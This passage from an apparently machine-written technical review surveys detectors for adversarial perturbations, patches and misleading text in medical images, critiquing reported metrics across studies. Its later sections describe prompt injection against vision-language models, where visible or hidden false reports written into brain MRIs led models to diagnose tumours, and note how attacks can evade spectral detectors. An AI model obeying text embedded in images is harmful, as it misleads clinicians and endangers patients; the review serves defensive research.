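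Shifting the slow pattern by one pixel, to −1, +1, +1, −1, changes the phase of F(1) from −45° to −135° but leaves every magnitude the same. The magnitudes therefore show which frequencies an attack adds, regardless of where in the image it adds them.

Some attacks and detectors use related transforms. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, is built only from cosine waves and gives real numbers instead of complex ones. The wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and three sets of finer details (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), and it preserves the location of each detail.

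### Tests on everyday photographs

Harder and colleagues compared detectors that use only the image with detectors that use the model's feature maps, which are deep features arranged in grids. The image-only detector applies the Fourier transform to each colour channel and classifies the image from all the magnitudes using logistic regression. The feature-map detectors apply the same transform to the outputs of several layers, so they need access to the model.

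The researchers attacked a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and kept about 8,000 pairs of successfully attacked images and their originals. FGSM, BIM and PGD had a budget of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or nearly eight grey levels. The CW attack and DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary and stops once it crosses, looked for the smallest change that worked. With a separate detector for each attack, the AUCs on new images, in per cent, were:

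| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, magnitude | 99.7 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 60.6 | 56.1 |
| Feature maps, magnitude | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| Feature maps, phase | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| LID | 90.8 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The image-only detector worked very well against the three attacks with a fixed budget, but was little better than guessing against the two that minimise the change to the image. An image-only detector based on phase did about as well as guessing against every attack, with AUCs of 50.5% to 52.8%.

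Feature maps helped detect the fainter attacks, mainly because of the network's last layers. Against DeepFool, the magnitude detector's AUC rose from 62.1% with the earliest layers to 94.8% with the last. Most of this gain probably comes from the deep features themselves, so these detectors also depend on one version of one model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Mahalanobis distance did better than the feature-map detectors against DeepFool and CW.

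The image-only detector did have an advantage against unfamiliar fixed-budget attacks. After training on BIM, it had an AUC of 99.8% against FGSM. Mahalanobis distance scored 20.0% in the same test, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies best reveal an attack. Against BIM, coefficients 8 to 16 and 16 to 24 gave AUCs of 98.0% and 98.5%, while coefficients 0 to 8 and 24 to 32 gave only 53.8% and 59.0%. They concluded that attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies, but they may have misread the results. A row of 32 pixels can't hold a wave with more than 16 cycles, and in the standard output of a Fourier transform, the coefficients above 16 mirror those below, just as F(3) mirrors F(1) in the four-pixel row. If the researchers kept this order, which they don't specify, their two middle bands contain the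 highest frequencies. That would also explain why the two outer bands gave similar results.

### Fainter attacks and false alarms

Several of the same researchers then tested this approach against AutoAttack, a standard benchmark that combines two versions of PGD with a query-based black-box attack and an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) reports that their image-only detector caught 99.3% of attacked ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The paper calls this figure "detection accuracy", but it is the true-positive rate, so it doesn't include false alarms.

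The false-positive rate can be estimated from the F1 score, which they also report. F1 combines the share of attacked images that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If the test set contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f give

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f), so f = 2t/F1 − 1 − t

With t = 0.993 and F1 = 0.871, f is about 0.29. The detector would therefore flag 29% of clean images. The same calculation for the other budgets on ImageNet gives:

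| Budget | Image only: attacks flagged | Image only: clean images flagged (estimate) | Feature maps: attacks flagged | Feature maps: clean images flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 29% | 98.7% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 91.3% | 45% | 97.3% | 10% |
| 2/255 | 72.0% | 67% | 83.3% | 19% |
| 1/255 | 56.3% | 55% | 69.3% | 35% |
| 0.5/255 | 58.0% | 55% | 59.0% | 41% |

At an attack budget of 1/255, the image-only detector flags clean and attacked images at almost the same rate, yet the attack still fools the classifier on 99.9% of the images.

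This is a serious problem for medical use, because the chest X-ray classifier described earlier failed almost completely at 1/255 and did little better at 0.3/255. A perturbation's energy is proportional to the square of its size, so one of 1/255 has only 1/64 of the energy of one of 8/255. A change of 0.3 grey levels has an average squared size of 0.09 per pixel, barely more than the average squared error of about 0.083 from rounding to whole grey levels when the file is saved. Medical images are often smoother than photographs, which may make faint attacks somewhat easier to detect, but Lorenz and colleagues tested only photographs.

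### Tests on brain MRI

Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, built a Fourier-based detector for models that outline structures in brain scans. They trained a network to reproduce the spectra of clean MRI slices. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

RE(x) = ‖x − D(x)‖

where x is the spectrum and D(x) is the network's copy of it. Because the network has only learned to copy clean spectra, it should make larger errors on attacked ones.

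The best detector used a U-Net, an architecture often used to outline organs. Its average AUC was 98.1% against attacks on three segmentation models, compared with 91.5% for a U-Net trained on the pixels. The AUC fell to 53.2% when the researchers left the zero frequency in the corner of the spectrum instead of moving it to the centre. Centring the spectrum only rearranges its values, so the layout must make the difference. A U-Net combines neighbouring values, and centring brings the low frequencies together instead of splitting them among the four corners.

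In *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (2024), Najafi, Morsali and colleagues applied a similar method to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. They used 86,437 MRI images in four classes, whose sizes ranged from 67,222 images without dementia to 488 with moderate dementia, and resampled them to balance the classes. They trained four classifiers on 80% of the images: a small convolutional network, Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

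The test set was 37% clean images and 63% attacked images, divided equally among seven attacks with perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. FGSM, BIM and PGD change the pixels directly. Three wavelet attacks (DWT-FGSM, DWT-PGD and DWT-Auto-PGD) change only the coarse, low-frequency part of the image. The seventh, the Spectrum Simulation Attack, uses the cosine transform to change mainly the middle frequencies.

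Najafi and colleagues' detector computes each image's Fourier transform and passes it to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds it. They tried three training losses and three ways of detecting an attack. The first detection method uses the reconstruction error, and the other two measure how far the code or the rebuilt output is from those of clean images. Reported scores ranged from 78.87% to 97.95% for the reconstruction error and from 41.86% to 80.36% for the other two methods.

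If these scores measure detection accuracy, many are very poor. Attacked images made up 63% of the test set, so a detector that flagged every image would be 63% accurate. Of the 48 scores for the code and the rebuilt output, 31 are below 63%, and most of the rest are only slightly above it.

They may not measure detection at all. The text presents them as detection results, but some closely match the classifiers' diagnostic accuracy. At 4/255, with the autoencoder trained on the "diffusion" loss, which penalises abrupt changes, the figures were:

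| Classifier | Diagnosis, clean images | Diagnosis, attacked images | Reconstruction error | Rebuilt output | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 97.95% | 41.87% | 97.95% | 42.19% | 41.86% |
| Inception v3 | 91.33% | 52.14% | 85.80% | 54.40% | 53.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.70% | 51.57% | 90.58% | 52.97% | 52.51% |
| VGG-16 | 91.08% | 61.75% | 86.61% | 61.17% | 61.18% |

With one exception, the scores for the code and the rebuilt output are within 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy on attacked images without any defence. The reconstruction-error scores never exceed the accuracy on clean images, for any classifier, loss or budget. Both results would be expected if the researchers had removed the flagged images and measured how often the classifier diagnosed the rest correctly. The exception is the small network at 8/255, where accuracy without a defence was 40.09% but the score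 for the rebuilt output was 62.37%, close to the result of flagging everything.

If the scores do measure diagnosis after filtering, the reconstruction-error filter probably removed most of the harmful images. But a detector that also rejected half the clean images could get the same score, and the study gives no false-positive rate.

Najafi and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on the entire dataset, which presumably includes the clean versions of the test images. It may therefore have reconstructed the clean images unusually well, making the attacked ones easier to separate. They don't report results for each attack, so it isn't clear whether the detector caught the low-frequency wavelet attacks.

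Park and colleagues' results are therefore the better medical evidence, although they cover only one family of attacks. Both studies used brain scans from OASIS, a public MRI collection, so they don't show whether the method works on other kinds of scan.

### Where a perturbation's energy lies

Recent work largely supports the idea that ordinary attacks change higher frequencies more than lower ones. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared clean and attacked photographs across several models, attacks and perturbation budgets. Changes in both magnitude and phase tended to grow with frequency, and low-frequency magnitudes hardly changed.

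*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text and supplies the image encoder for many VLMs. The gradient that an attacker would follow had 89% to 95% of its energy in the middle and high frequencies, depending on the version of CLIP.

The frequencies that a perturbation changes depend on the model and the images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of PGD perturbations and reports that a standard ImageNet classifier relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 classifier did. An image-only detector doesn't need the diagnostic model's parameters, but it still depends partly on that model because attackers tailor perturbations to the model's weaknesses. Updating the model could therefore move the perturbations to other frequencies.

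Researchers disagree about whether attacks add or remove high-frequency energy. *FeatureLens* (2025) detects attacks from the energy in three frequency bands, on the grounds that perturbations amplify high frequencies. In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assume that attacks weaken them. Both could be right about different attacks, since an alternating pattern adds high-frequency energy while smoothing removes it. A detector that checks for only one of these changes could miss attacks that cause the other.

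Zhong and colleagues tested the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy on images that carried hidden instructions for a VLM or made it ignore its safety rules. The ratio alone had an AUC of only 65% to 68%. A measure of how evenly the energy is spread across the spectrum reached 82% to 84%, and averaging the two raised the AUC to about 87%. The test of hidden instructions included only 25 clean images, too few for a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate.

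A more promising approach is to remove the high frequencies and check whether the model's response changes. Huang, Zhang and Song (2024), in *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction*, filter an image's spectrum, rebuild the image, and check whether the classifier's predictions for the two versions agree. Nie and colleagues compare CLIP's features before and after blurring:

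C(x) = f(x) · f(x_low) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x_low)‖)

f(x) is the features of the original image, and f(x_low) is the features of the blurred one. C(x) is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction, and the detector flags an image if C(x) is below 0.85. Blurring removes much of a high-frequency attack, so it changes the features of an attacked image sharply, while those of an ordinary photograph stay similar.

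This method had an AUC above 95% on each of 15 image collections against PGD with perturbations limited to 1/255, a limit at which Lorenz and colleagues' image-only detector performed at about chance. The two tests used different models and attacks, but the advantage makes sense because a perturbation too faint to stand out in the spectrum can still change the features a lot. Medical images may be harder for this method because the details that matter for diagnosis are sometimes very fine. Blurring a mammogram could erase tiny calcifications, which might shift the features of a clean image as well.

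### Perturbations confined to low frequencies

All of these methods have difficulty detecting attacks that avoid high frequencies. After each PGD step, the attacker can compute the perturbation's Fourier transform, delete the high-frequency coefficients and convert the result back into pixels.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested frequency-restricted attacks on a small VLM, using 400 multiple-choice questions about everyday images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded 79.0% of the time when limited to low frequencies, 82.3% when limited to high frequencies, and 81.3% with no restriction. Avoiding high frequencies barely lowered the success rate. However, the model may have been unusually easy to disturb, since random noise in any frequency band also changed about half of its answers.

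Nie and colleagues found a much larger disadvantage for low-frequency attacks on CLIP. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible wavy marks. They also argue mathematically that restricting an attack to low frequencies makes it less effective. But they assume that the most effective perturbations are mostly high-frequency, so the argument adds little evidence beyond the measurement.

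The two findings are compatible if restricting an attack to low frequencies makes it harder mainly at small perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the budget may be large enough for an attack to succeed with any frequencies. If low-frequency attacks on medical models also needed eight times the usual budget, they would require about 8/255 instead of 1/255. A clinician might mistake a gradual change of eight grey levels across an X-ray for uneven exposure. None of these studies measured how much more budget low-frequency attacks need on medical images.

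Some attacks produce low-frequency perturbations without an explicit filter. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes one that changes an image's compressed code instead of its pixels. The network that turns the code back into an image produces smooth changes, with most of their energy near zero frequency. Najafi and colleagues also cite a 2019 attack that searches at random among low-frequency cosine patterns. A spectral detector could therefore miss an attack that was not designed to evade it.

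### Compression, resizing and different kinds of scan

Routine processing can erase the signal a spectral detector relies on. Suppose software halves the resolution of the four-pixel row by averaging neighbouring pairs. The alternating pattern, +1, −1, +1, −1, becomes 0, 0. The slow pattern, +1, +1, −1, −1, becomes +1, −1, the fastest variation a two-pixel row can hold. JPEG compression also removes fine variation, because it rounds high-frequency coefficients more coarsely than low-frequency ones.

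If processing erases the perturbation, the attack usually fails too, and missing it does no harm. False alarms are a bigger concern. Sharpening an image amplifies its high frequencies, and heavy compression leaves edges between blocks of pixels, so a clean image's spectrum can look like that of an attacked one. Wani and colleagues found that adding text to an image spreads energy across the whole spectrum. Many X-rays carry letters that mark the patient's left or right side, so a detector fitted on unmarked images might flag them. A visible adversarial patch also has sharp edges, so it would be hard to tell apart from such a marker by frequency alone.

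An unusual spectrum can also indicate a problem other than an attack. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) groups chest X-rays by their spectra to find images on which a classifier fails because of the signal itself. An attack detector might flag the same images. That could be useful, since the classifier's diagnosis would be unreliable, but the flag wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

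Normal spectra also differ between types of scan. Ultrasound images contain speckle, a fine grain that fills the high frequencies, so an added perturbation would probably stand out less than in a smooth MRI slice. Even a single CT examination can produce very different spectra, because radiology departments often reconstruct the same measurements twice, with a sharp setting for bone and a smooth one for soft tissue. A detector fitted only on the smooth images could mistake the sharp ones for attacks, so a hospital would probably need a separate threshold for each type of scan and reconstruction setting.

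## Detecting adversarial patches and other local changes

A frequency spectrum combines every part of an image, so it can't show where a change is. This hardly matters for a perturbation that covers the whole image, but an adversarial patch leaves most of the image untouched. A detector that finds the altered area can show a clinician which area is suspicious, or cover that area and run the model on the rest.

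### How patches differ from perturbations

| | Adversarial perturbation | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each pixel | Often one grey level or less on medical images | Up to the full range of grey levels |
| Area | Usually the whole image | Often a few per cent of the image |
| Visibility | Normally invisible | Visible, though its purpose may not be obvious |
| Reuse | Usually computed for one image | One patch can work on many images |
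| Printing and rescanning | Some perturbations survive | Attackers can design the patch to survive |
| Trace in deep features | Small shifts in many regions that add up | Large shifts that begin in a few regions |
| Trace in the spectrum | Mostly middle and high frequencies | Spread over all frequencies |

A 32 by 32 patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 2%. If a perturbation changes every pixel by one grey level, the squared changes add up to 50,176. If a patch changes each of its pixels by 100 grey levels, they add up to 10,240,000, about 200 times as much, so the patch is a far stronger signal but is confined to 2% of the image.

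Averaging anomaly scores across an image can hide a small patch. Suppose a detector divides the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and scores each one, and a patch exactly fills four of them. If those four squares score 10 and the other 192 score 1, the average is (4 × 10 + 192 × 1) / 196 = 1.18, compared with 1 if every square scored 1. Ordinary differences between patients could easily shift the average by that much. The maximum score is 10, which stands out clearly.

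A detector that uses the maximum has 196 chances to raise a false alarm on every clean image. If each clean square had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the detector would flag 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶, or about 18%, of clean images. To bring this down to 1%, the chance per square would have to be about 0.005%. Many patch detectors therefore also check whether the suspicious squares form a compact shape.

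A compact change also spreads its energy across frequencies. In the four-pixel row described earlier, the alternating pattern put all 16 units of its power into the highest frequency. Changing any single pixel by 2 also adds 16 units, but puts 4 into each of the four coefficients. Real patches are larger, and their spectra depend on their patterns, but sharp edges and fine detail spread their energy in much the same way. A detector that checks one frequency band would therefore capture only part of a patch's energy.

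Deep-feature detectors might still catch patches, because a patch can't change a classifier's prediction without changing the features in its last layers. The main medical tests of kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance used only perturbations, so they provide no direct evidence about patches.

### Patches on medical images

Finlayson and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations and patches on classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They computed a separate PGD perturbation for each image, but used Brown and colleagues' method to make patches that would work on any image.

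As a control, they also made patches from natural images. They took the image that the classifier assigned most confidently to the wrong diagnosis and pasted it onto the test images as a patch of the same size. If these patches had worked as well as the computed ones, the attack would have owed little to its special pattern. The classifiers' accuracies were:

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
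|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box perturbation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Transferred perturbation | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| White-box patch | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Transferred patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Natural-image patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Patches transferred better than perturbations on chest X-rays and skin images, so an attacker without the model's parameters might prefer a patch. The classifiers were also more confident on images with white-box patches than on clean images, with average confidence between 98.8% and 99.7%.

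On chest X-rays, the natural patches lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, but they reduced the classifier's diagnostic AUC from 93.7% to 53.9%, close to guessing. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung and the classifier kept labeling them negative. A pasted piece of another patient's image can therefore disrupt a diagnosis without any computed pattern, and a detector that searches for unnatural texture would probably miss it.

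These patches may have been large. The researchers set their scale to 0.4. If this is a fraction of the image's width, a square patch would cover 16% of the image. The results don't show that a 2% patch would work as well on medical images.

Finlayson and colleagues also point out that storing a fingerprint of each image at capture wouldn't protect against a patch on the camera lens, because the fingerprint would match the altered image. This is a strong reason to examine the image itself.

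### Maps of local entropy and edges

One way to find a patch is to measure how unpredictable each part of the image is. The entropy of a small window is

H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g, summed over all grey levels g

where p_g is the share of the window's pixels that have grey level g. A window with a single grey level has an entropy of 0 bits. If half its pixels are black and half are white, the entropy is 1 bit, and if all 256 grey levels are equally common, it is 8 bits.

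Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Jedi* that adversarial patches have high entropy because an attacker has to pack a lot of information into a small area. They compared 50 by 50 windows from patches and from everyday photographs, and found that the average entropy of the patches was at least 30% higher. When they optimised a patch from a uniform starting image, its entropy quickly rose to nearly that of random noise. The entropy ranges of patches and photographs overlapped slightly because some natural scenes are also very detailed.

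Their defence, Jedi, has four steps:

1. It slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position.
2. It keeps the areas whose entropy exceeds a threshold, t = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images, w₁ sets how cautious the defence is, and w₂ adjusts for the image under test.
3. It discards scattered fragments, which usually come from natural edges. An autoencoder trained on the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches then fills in the rest of the outline.
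4. It paints over the outlined area using nearby pixels, and the model reads the repaired image.

*SpaNN* (2025), which concerns images with several patches, also describes a version of Jedi that detects attacks by running the model on the original and repaired images and checking whether the answers differ.

Researchers measure how well a method locates a patch using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover together. If the predicted outline of a 32 by 32 pixel patch is the right size but 8 pixels too far to the left, the two squares share 768 pixels and together cover 1,280, so the IoU is 0.6.

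Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the IoU exceeded 0.5. They compared Jedi with local gradient smoothing, which looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and with Jujutsu, which uses a map of the areas that most influence the model's answer:

| Photographs | Jedi | Gradient smoothing | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 87.20% | 44.50% | 10.85% |
| Pascal VOC, everyday scenes | 90.71% | 34.30% | 19.22% |
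| CASIA, people indoors | 93.49% | 57.25% | Not tested |
| INRIA, people outdoors, with natural-looking patches | 38.80% | 73.11% | Not tested |

They report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats this figure. That average covers only the first three rows, and including the natural-looking patches lowers it to 77.6%. The simpler gradient method did much better than Jedi on those patches.

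*Jujutsu* (2021) itself reports detecting over 97% of attacked images with a false-positive rate of 0.67%. This may be consistent with the low figures in the table, because a detector can correctly flag an image while outlining the patch badly, and the two studies used different tests. A rough outline may be enough for a hospital that only wants to send suspicious images to a radiologist.

Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) look for patches by searching for areas with many edges and details. On photographs that contained patches, the areas they outlined had an IoU of over 88% with the actual patches.

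None of these tests used medical images, where entropy and edge detection could give quite different results. For example, a window containing part of a metal side marker might have 20% white pixels and the rest black. It would have strong edges but an entropy of only 0.72 bits, because entropy depends on how common each grey level is, not on how the pixels are arranged. An edge detector might flag the marker while an entropy detector did not. In ultrasound, by contrast, speckle contains many grey levels and could raise the entropy of the whole image, so an entropy threshold fitted to X-rays would probably be useless.

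### Networks trained to outline patches

A defender can also train a network to recognise patches, just as other networks learn to outline organs. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a U-Net to do this, first on 55,000 attacked images from each of two collections and then on new patches designed to mislead the U-Net itself.

The U-Net labels each pixel as patch or background, but it may miss part of a patch. The second stage, shape completion, relies on the patch being a square of known size, s by s. It covers every such square that differs from the U-Net's outline by at most a chosen fraction γ of the square's area.

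For example, suppose the U-Net marks 900 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 patch and nothing else. Its outline differs from the true square by 124 pixels, or 12%. If γ is 20%, the method covers the true square, so no part of the patch remains. It also covers nearby squares that are similar enough, which hides some of the surrounding image. If the U-Net's error is greater than γ, the guarantee no longer applies. When the patch size is unknown, the method repeats the process for several possible sizes.

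Liu and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on object detectors, models that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each one. They measured mean average precision, which rises with correct detections and falls with false ones. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a 100 by 100 patch cut the score from 49.0% to 14.4%. Segment and Complete restored it to 45.0% without lowering the score on clean images, but worked less well on fainter patches.

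The evidence from printed patches is weaker. The researchers tested 138 photographs of six printed patches and report that the attack success rate fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. The attacks had been computed on other models, and most failed even against the undefended model.

In a hospital, the outline of the suspicious area would be more useful as an alert than as a guide for automatic repair. Segment and Complete replaces that area with black pixels, and on an X-ray the area might contain the lesion. Liu and colleagues note that the outline can also serve as an alert. The hospital would still need a U-Net trained on its own types of scan, including clean scans with markers and implants, because a network trained only on photographs would not have learned to treat those as normal.

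### Covering parts of the image and comparing answers

A third approach works regardless of what the patch looks like. The defender covers one part of the image at a time and runs the model on each version. Most versions still contain the patch, but at least one hides it completely. A defence called Minority Reports raises an alarm if the model's answer for that version differs from its answers for the others.

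Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, go further and try to recover the correct answer. Their method works in two rounds:

1. It covers each of 36 overlapping areas in turn. If the model gives the same answer every time, the method returns that answer.
2. If the answers differ, it examines each answer that disagrees with the majority. It keeps the mask that produced that answer and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If the answer stays the same every time, the method returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the method returns the majority answer.

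The second round works because if the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the image is clean, and adding another mask should make little difference to the model's answer. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it, and the answer should change.

The masks have to be large enough to leave no gaps. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the distance s between positions and the mask width m are

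s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉  and  m = p + s − 1

where ⌈…⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, s is 33 and m is 64. Each mask therefore covers 64 by 64 pixels, or about 8% of the image, to make sure that one of them hides a patch covering 2%.

PatchCleanser also provides a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, for particular images. To certify a clean image whose correct answer is known, the researchers run the model on it with every possible pair of masks. If all the answers are correct, no patch of the assumed size, whatever its pattern or position, can make PatchCleanser give a wrong answer on that image.

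The proof rules out a wrong answer at each step. A wrong answer can't be unanimous in the first round, because one mask hides the patch and restores the correct answer. It can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks also hides the patch. The method can't fall back on a wrong majority answer, because the correct minority answer would already have passed the second round.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of clean images, compared with 84.8% for the same model without it. It certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each, and 20.5% against a patch covering a quarter of the image. These percentages estimate how often the guarantee holds, but a hospital can't check whether it holds for a new scan, because certification requires knowing the correct diagnosis. The guarantee also doesn't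 hold if the patch is larger than the defender assumed.

This protection takes a lot of computing. Tarchoun and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with 36 masks correctly classified 64.00% of attacked ImageNet images but took about ten times as long as Jedi, which correctly classified 64.36% but, unlike PatchCleanser, provides no guarantee.

PatchCleanser has a more serious problem on medical images, because a diagnosis may depend on one small area. Suppose a clean X-ray shows a lung tumour smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. If the masks are sure to hide any patch of that size, one of them will also hide the tumour, and the model's prediction will change from "tumour" to "no tumour". In the second round, PatchCleanser keeps that mask in place and adds another, so the tumour stays covered and every prediction is "no tumour". PatchCleanser then returns "no tumour" as its final answer.

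If the X-ray shows an area 40 centimetres wide, 32 pixels correspond to almost 6 centimetres, so the problem would affect many real tumours. It is hard to see in ImageNet photographs because the main object usually fills much more of the picture. The method may still suit findings that affect a large part of the image, but a hospital would have to test this for each diagnosis.

Minority Reports would also react to the covered tumour, but it would raise a false alarm instead of returning a wrong diagnosis. Guaranteeing detection is also easier than guaranteeing a correct answer. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, Minority Reports could guarantee detection of a patch covering 2% of the image for up to 74.3% of ImageNet images. They see its inability to answer after an alarm as a weakness in systems such as driverless cars, where nobody can take over. This matters less in a hospital, where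 a radiologist can read the image instead.

Some researchers also apply sliding masks to adversarial images in general. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a score called Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy, on the grounds that masking disrupts a model's predictions more for adversarial images than for clean ones.

### Filtered-ViT and its medical test

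In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) try to weaken patches before classifying the image. They use a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into small squares and compares them with one another. A filter first replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours, which a few extreme pixels can't easily shift. The transformer then classifies many partial views of the filtered image, each showing only one block or strip, and combines the results.

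The researchers put one to four patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs. They compared Filtered-ViT with Smoothed-ViT, an earlier system that uses partial views but no filter. The accuracies under attack were:

| Patches on each image | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| One, covering 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| Two, covering 1% each | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Three, covering 1% each | 48.4% | 39.9% |
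| Four, covering 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| One, covering 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The filter helped most against several small patches and made almost no difference against one large patch, probably because the filter's largest window is only 7 by 7 pixels. A patch covering 1% of a 224 by 224 image is about 22 pixels wide, so in the middle of the patch the filter only mixes patch pixels with one another.

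Some details of the study are hard to interpret. The researchers report that Filtered-ViT's accuracy on clean images was 85.1% in the one-patch test and 79.8% in the four-patch test, although clean images contain no patches. They may have changed the system's settings between tests, but they don't explain the difference. They also describe the central component first as a median filter and later as a training objective based on a statistical distribution.

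The medical test used two scans with natural artefacts and no adversarial patches. The first was a chest X-ray in which a standard ViT mistook the patient's pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. The second was a brain MRI scan with a dark spot caused by a distortion of the magnetic field. The standard ViT diagnosed small bleeds in 85% of trials, and Filtered-ViT in 58%.

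Two scans are too few to establish how well a method works, and the study doesn't explain how the trials on each scan differed. It also reports no results on similar scans with real masses or bleeds. A filter that removes bright, sharply bounded objects might remove a calcified nodule as well as a pacemaker. The study is still useful because it shows that ordinary medical objects can mislead a model in the same way as a patch.

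Work on protecting this type of network continues. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) proposes separating out some of the squares and applying random transformations to them.

### Misleading text written into an image

An attacker may not need to compute a patch to mislead a VLM, because many VLMs can read text in images. A false diagnosis written on a scan is also a local change that leaves the anatomy intact, but it works through the meaning of the words. The same sentence can therefore mislead many models, and it needn't look like noise. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that medical VLMs are vulnerable to instructions hidden in their input.

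In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested how added text affected ten VLMs' answers about 600 brain MRI studies. They asked each model whether each study showed a tumour, first without added text, then with a visible false radiology report, and then with text that human reviewers couldn't see. They also tested protective instructions in the prompt as a defence. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis.

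| Condition | Median accuracy | Tumour-free studies diagnosed with a tumour (median) | Median attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 69% | 41% | – |
| Visible report | Not reported | 100% | 97% |
| Hidden text | 43% | 84% | 57% |
| Hidden text with protective prompt | 56% | 67% | 44% |

With the visible report, all ten models diagnosed a tumour in every tumour-free study. Without any attack, the models typically made this mistake in about 41% of tumour-free studies, and the hidden text roughly doubled that rate. The protective prompt helped somewhat, but three models still diagnosed a tumour in every tumour-free study.

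One likely reason is that VLMs rely heavily on text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that every model's accuracy fell below chance, to between 17% and 34%, when X-rays were paired with the clinical histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis. Conflicting images reduced accuracy much less. The misleading histories were separate from the images, but a model that gives a written history more weight than an X-ray may well be misled by text printed on the X-ray too.

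The detectors described so far are poorly suited to this attack. Printed letters contain few grey levels, so they may have low entropy, and a U-Net trained on noisy patches has no false radiology reports in its training data. A better tool is optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in images. It would have to detect text at least as faint as the VLM can read, or hidden text would go undetected.

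Many clean scans carry a patient's name, a side marker or the machine's settings, so finding text isn't enough to identify an attack. A more selective defence could check whether the text contains a diagnosis or an instruction. If it does, the system could paint over the text, ask the model the same question about both versions, and refer the scan to a clinician if the answers differ. This resembles the alarm version of Jedi, with OCR in place of the entropy map. Removing all text automatically would be simpler, but it could remove the letter that distinguishes left from right.

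Akbasli and colleagues conclude that prompts alone don't provide enough protection. They recommend that hospitals treat text in images as untrusted, check where images come from, and require a person to verify the result.

### Markers, implants and real lesions

The main objection to local detectors is that clean medical images contain many objects that resemble patches. Besides side markers, these include rulers, pacemakers and surgical clips. Some marks are added to help the model. *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* explores drawing arrows, boxes and circles on X-rays to direct a model's attention to a suspected abnormality.

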